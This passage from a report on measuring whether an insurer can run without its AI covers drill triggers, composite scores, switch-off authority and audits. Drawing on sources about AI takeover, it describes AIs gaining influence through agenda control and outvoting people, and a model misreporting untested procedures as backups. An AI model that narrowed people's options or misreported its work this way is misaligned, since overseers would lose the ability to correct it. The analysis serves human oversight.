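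The insurer would set off the monthly trigger immediately because its coverage is at most 60%. It would also set off the yearly trigger because it needs 30 working days and half its tolerance is five. Both alarms would be correct, though managers may want to relax the triggers to avoid starting with them.

The quarterly trigger is adapted from NEI's *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023), a draft from the US nuclear industry's trade association. The draft would count the objectives a plant missed in drills over the previous eight quarters and rate zero or one miss green and two or more yellow. With one drill a quarter, a team with a 5% chance of missing its target each time would have about a 6% chance of at least two misses by bad luck, compared with about 74% for a team with a 30% chance of missing each time. The rule would therefore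 catch most weak teams with few false alarms, and much sooner than a test for a trend.

An organization can also lower its count of failures by holding fewer drills. The NRC has separate indicators for drill performance and drill participation, and the insurer should likewise report any drill it skipped.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC based the first threshold for its indicators on past performance, placing it where 95% of reactors did better. The more serious thresholds largely reflected higher risk. The insurer should base its triggers on the minimum service and the impact tolerance, which do not depend on how other firms are doing. If it based them on other insurers' performance, and most had already lost the ability to work without AI, the same loss at the insurer would count as acceptable.

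### Restating old figures

Over ten years, the insurer will correct mistakes, change its definitions and reorganize its work. NEI (2001) included guidance on correcting data that nuclear plants had already submitted, and the insurer needs similar rules before its first report.

The insurer should restate old figures when it changes how it counts, but not when its circumstances change. If business grows and urgent claims rise from 400 to 500 a day, coverage falls from 60% to 48%. That decline is real, so the earlier 60% should stand. If the insurer instead reaches 500 by widening its definition of "urgent", it should recalculate earlier years under the new definition, because otherwise readers would see a decline that never happened.

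For at least one year after any change of definition, the insurer should publish the figure on both the old and new basis, as it would when adopting a new list of processes. It should keep the original numbers visible beside the restated ones, with the date and reason for each restatement. If managers could overwrite the original numbers, a series of small corrections could erase a decline from the record.

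The insurer can restate old figures only if it has the underlying records. If it lowers its permitted error rate from 2% to 1%, for example, it needs the daily counts and the rechecked claims from an old drill, not just the final time, to recalculate the result. It should keep those records, the old procedures and the set of test claims for as long as it publishes the series. If they no longer exist, it should mark a break in the series and start again with a new baseline rather than guess the old result.

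## Combining the measures and judging human control

A single score that combines the four measures can rise while an organization loses the ability to work without AI. Even a good score would not show that people still direct the organization. A board may ask for one anyway, because it is easier to follow and to compare between firms than four measures a year, each with its own definitions and restatements.

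### A recovery score based on a yes-or-no answer

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a scoring system for deciding whether to automate a role. It comes from the AI lab of the bank Santander and includes a recovery score, in which a higher number means more risk:

recovery score = 0.5 × backup + 0.5 × (1 − hours ÷ 48)

"Backup" is 0.3 if a manual backup process exists and 0.7 if not. "Hours" is how long the organization can tolerate an interruption, capped at 48. A role with no backup and a one-hour tolerance scores 0.35 + 0.49 = 0.84. With a backup, it scores 0.15 + 0.49 = 0.64.

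The backup question is yes-or-no, and a firm can answer yes without testing anything. A manager could get the lower score by finding an old procedure on a shared drive.

The tolerance can make the score even more misleading. A firm with no backup that said it could tolerate 24 hours instead of one would score 0.60, better than the role with a backup. The insurer tolerates ten working days below its minimum service, so if its written instructions counted as a backup, settlement would score 0.15, the lowest risk possible, even though people would need 30 working days to reach the minimum. The formula compares the tolerance with a fixed 48 hours and leaves out how long people would take.

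After rescaling, the recovery score makes up 35% of a resilience score, and a role that scores at least 0.70 for resilience stays with people. In one example, sorting incidents when live systems break scores 0.82. Answering yes to the backup question would lower this to 0.72, so people would still keep the job. The same answer would lower a role at 0.75 to 0.65, and it would no longer have to stay with people.

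The system also assumes by default that resilience risk falls by 0.02 a year as AI becomes more reliable. At that rate, the risk for the incident job with its untested backup would fall below 0.70 within three years, even if nobody had practised it. The lab's software does not yet make such projections.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues designed the score for decisions made before automation, not to show that people could take work back. They acknowledge that the lab's experts chose the weights, that they have no validation results yet, and that two assessors might answer the questions differently. They also warn that a firm could adjust the settings to justify cost cuts, and want every change signed and dated.

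### An average that rises as reversion becomes impossible

Suppose the insurer builds its own score by converting the four measures to percentages and averaging them. Over the next year it recruits enough handlers and fraud reviewers for its minimum service, drills more procedures, and buys backups for five of its six single points of failure. It also assigns an AI agent to release payments, dismisses the ten people who did that job, and removes their software.

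| Component | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact tolerance ÷ time to manual operation | 33% | 0% |
| Average coverage of settlement, fraud review and payment release | 73% | 67% |
| Processes with a tested manual procedure | 60% | 95% |
| AI dependencies that would not stop settlement alone | 70% | 96% |
| Arithmetic mean | 59% | 64% |
| Geometric mean | 57% | 0% |
| Lowest component | 33% | 0% |

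The ordinary average rises by five points, although nobody can now pay a claim without AI. Caperna (2023) explains in *Aggregation methods*, training material from the European Commission, that an arithmetic mean lets a high score in one component fully offset a low score in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four components and takes the fourth root, allows only partial offsetting. It correctly falls to zero here, but if the first component had been 1% instead of 0%, the geometric mean would still have been 28%.

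Averaging coverage across functions is part of the problem. If the insurer used the coverage of its weakest function instead, the overall average would fall from 56% to 48%. That is still far too high, because the insurer cannot pay anyone.

### Using the lowest rating

The U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting* (2010), which a newer edition has since replaced, based a unit's overall rating on the worst of four ratings, for personnel, equipment on hand, equipment condition and training. Commanders could not change those four ratings. They could raise or lower the overall rating if they gave reasons, though most needed a superior's approval to change it by more than one level. In combined ratings for larger formations, an area a unit had not measured counted as the worst rating. The insurer should copy that rule. Otherwise its managers could improve the result by not measuring a weakness.

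Letting commanders change the overall rating made the rating harder to trust. GAO's *Military Readiness* (1996), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that some Air Force commanders had kept their units' ratings raised for five months or longer. Army commanders also raised ratings, and officials could not tell afterwards whether the increases were justified. Air Force officials defended the practice because commanders know things that the four ratings leave out. The insurer could get that benefit by letting managers comment on a figure they cannot change.

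Using the lowest rating also hides progress on the other components. If the insurer spent the year only drilling more procedures, its lowest rating would stay at 33%. Which component is lowest depends on the scales, and nobody has shown that taking three times as long as the tolerance allows (33%) is worse than having 60% of the necessary people.

Relying on the lowest rating can also miss weaknesses that nobody rates. A later report in GAO's *Military Readiness* series found that most active Army units had their major equipment and kept it working. But the Army was short of skilled maintenance staff and might have struggled to keep the equipment running through two wars at once. The Army's readiness reports were not comprehensive enough to reveal every such weakness.

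### One answer and a short table

Better resources do not always produce better results. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that US military resource ratings improved in 10 of 19 mission areas between fiscal years 2017 and 2019, while ratings of the ability to carry out missions improved in only five. According to Inside Defense, resource ratings for air and space forces rose over the five years to fiscal 2021, while mission ratings fell.

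Three of the four reversibility measures describe resources (certified people and tested procedures) or weak points (AI dependencies). Only the fourth, time to manual operation, measured in a full drill, shows whether people can deliver the service without AI.

The insurer could therefore begin its report by stating whether people can deliver the minimum service within the impact tolerance. For each essential task, it could use the answers from the Army's 2010 rules. "Yes" meant that a unit could do the task and, if possible, had demonstrated it. "Qualified yes" meant that the Army expected the unit to succeed but had not seen it do so. If the answer for any task was "no", the overall answer was also "no".

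For the insurer the answer is no, and a short table can explain why.

| Measure | Latest figure | Required | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to manual operation | 30 working days | 10 | Estimate; no full drill |
| Urgent claims people could settle a day | At most 240 | 400 | Certified handlers and their speed in drills |
| Processes with a tested manual procedure | 24 of 40 (14 with results still current) | Set by the board | Drill log |
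| AI dependencies that would stop settlement alone | 6 of 20 | Set by the board | Dependency map |

The board can also use the table to decide what to do. Buying backup AI tools, for example, would improve the last row, but the answer would still be no.

### Ability, authority and willingness

If the insurer certifies enough people, its staff could do the essential work without the AI. But human control also depends on who has the authority to switch off the AI and whether they would accept the consequences.

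*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists six factors that affect people's ability to stop an AI-driven process: whether they can locate it, observe it, and isolate it, whether they have authority over it, whether they depend on it, and whether they have an independent fallback. The paper does not combine these into an index because the factors' effects vary. For example, extra copies of an AI can keep a service running if one fails, but can also make the AI harder to shut down.

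Authority is fairly easy to test. During a drill, an auditor could ask the manager on duty to switch off the settlement model, and the auditor could record whether the manager had the necessary permission and access. Drills should take place at night or on holidays as well as when senior managers are in the office.

Willingness to switch off the AI is harder to test, but the cost of doing so gives some idea of it. Suppose people can settle all 400 urgent claims by hand each day while the other 1,600 pile up. Over ten days, the delays add up to 88,000 days of waiting. If each day of waiting costs the insurer $5, switching off the AI costs $440,000. If leaving a faulty model running for those ten days would cost $2 million, a manager going by these sums alone would switch it off only if the chance of a fault seemed higher than 22%. If people could also settle half of the less urgent claims,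 that threshold would fall to 11%.

These costs are invented. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's profits might demand much stronger evidence of a fault before switching the AI off. The insurer could approve a switch-off budget in advance so that nobody had to defend the expense during an emergency. It could also record how long managers took to act on each serious warning. Their staff can cause delays too, as the Pentagon found when some employees put off replacing Claude.

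### Who is able to decide

Moon and Boudreaux offer an alternative model that measures authority more directly. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to track "decisive coalitions", groups able to settle an outcome. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. The model's three metrics are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

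Suppose a committee of five sets the insurer's claims policy by majority vote. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

| Committee | Coalitions of people only | Mixed | AIs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 people and 2 AIs | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people and 3 AIs | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The minimal coalitions have three members in every row, so the change appears in their membership rather than their size. With two AIs on the committee, every majority still includes a person. With three, the AIs can form a majority on their own, and the people now need at least one AI's vote to form one.

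AI can also gain influence without a vote by shaping the options that people see, which Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. If an AI picked three policies out of a hundred for five human members to consider, all ten coalitions would still consist of people. The insurer should record who chose the options as well as who voted. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest way to lose influence, because people would not know about the options that AI had excluded.

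At the end point of the model, a single minimal coalition decides everything. A company whose owner made every decision would also fit that description, so the measure is informative about AI only if it includes who belongs to the coalition.

Boudreaux gives three reasons people might be unable to regain control, which closely match authority, ability and cost. AIs in control would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills, and removing AI from many decisions would be expensive and complicated.

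Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes decisions. They also want organizations to benchmark their capacity to restore human decision-making, which depends on expertise, institutional knowledge and ways for people to deliberate. The four reversibility measures cover much of the expertise but very little of the deliberation. The insurer could test deliberation by having its committee set a claims policy using options and forecasts that staff had prepared without AI.

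### Heavy use of AI and loss of power

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that many proposed measures do not separate uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. People who have AI write all their code may simply be getting more done. Boudreaux reports feeling more capable with AI after using it to build apps and simulations that once seemed out of reach.

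Research on individual users supports the distinction. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. They did not treat deferring to AI as disempowerment in itself, and they found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But consumer chats provide little evidence about a firm that has reorganized its work around AI.

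The objection is a serious problem for "automation debt", another measure from Rodríguez Arias and colleagues, which is the share of a process, weighted by working time, that their system would automate. A share of 80% or more triggers a warning unless regulation requires human involvement in at least one task. They describe the share as how much of the process the organization can no longer operate manually, but a firm could automate every task and still keep a practised team in reserve. The warning is also unreliable because one legally required approver would cancel it even if nobody could do the other tasks. Similarly, a raw count of AI dependencies measures use more than loss of power.

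The objection mostly doesn't apply to measures of what people can do without AI. An insurer whose AI settled 99% of claims would still have full coverage if a practised team could take over the minimum service. But these measures could overstate human control, because a firm could pass every drill while its managers approved whatever the AI proposed.

They could also understate it, since people can direct work that they cannot do by hand. A commenter on the LessWrong post gives the example of a composer, who can use an instrument to create music that would be impossible with the voice alone. The insurer's staff could never compare 2 million pairs of claims themselves, but they can still decide which kinds of fraud to look for and whether the search is worth its cost.

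The post suggests other evidence of disempowerment, such as whether people can predict what a system will do, report feeling disempowered, or approve decisions they should reject. Self-reports may warn of disempowerment too late. Anthropic found that users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations favourably at the time, but poorly when they appeared to have acted on the results.

Planting errors is a better test, and it helps explain changes in how often people override AI, one of the trends RAND suggests watching. Suppose handlers used to override 5% of the AI's settlements and now override 1%. Either the AI has improved or the handlers have stopped checking. If they catch 19 of 20 planted errors, improvement is the more likely explanation, but if they catch only 4, they are probably approving settlements without checking them. Another commenter notes that institutions may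 fail to act on errors that overseers correctly identify, for example because they worry about liability. The insurer should also record what managers did after handlers reported each error.

### Who compiles the figures

People who benefit from a good figure should not have sole control over it. Army officials told GAO that many commanders regarded readiness reports as "report cards" on their own performance and tried to make their units look as good as possible. If the insurer paid bonuses for high coverage, its managers would have a similar reason to choose easy drills or keep lapsed handlers on the list. The insurer would do better to reward managers for reporting weaknesses accurately and fixing them on time.

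Using AI to compile the figures creates a different problem, because a model might record a written procedure as a working backup, or the same fault might affect both the claims and the report about them. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues keep language models out of their scoring so that the same answers always produce the same result. They do let a model divide a process into tasks, which users can edit before scoring. Even that use would affect the insurer's figures, because the share of procedures tested depends on how the work is divided.

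People should therefore approve the list of processes and, once a year, recalculate the figures without AI, using drill logs and staff records. If nobody can do this, the calculation is another function that the insurer cannot perform manually.

An outside auditor could choose the date and teams for a drill, check that all AI services were off, and report directly to the board. The auditor could retest a random sample of handlers instead of everyone. If 12 of the 60 certified handlers could no longer do the work, a sample of ten would have a 91% chance of including at least one of them. Giving those ten the 30-claim test would take about 75 working days in total. An auditor who depends on the insurer for future business may still be reluctant to report bad results, which is a reason for a regulator to choose the auditor.

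RAND researchers are developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making. These audits could complement a drill by examining who sets the options and who has the power to decide, which a test of claims handling would miss.

Auditors should report their own figures alongside the managers' rather than replace them. Under the Army's 2010 rules, senior commanders could correct errors in a unit's report and add comments, but they could not change the unit commander's assessment. If the insurer's managers report 60 competent handlers and the auditor's tests suggest 48, the board should see both numbers and the reasons for the difference.
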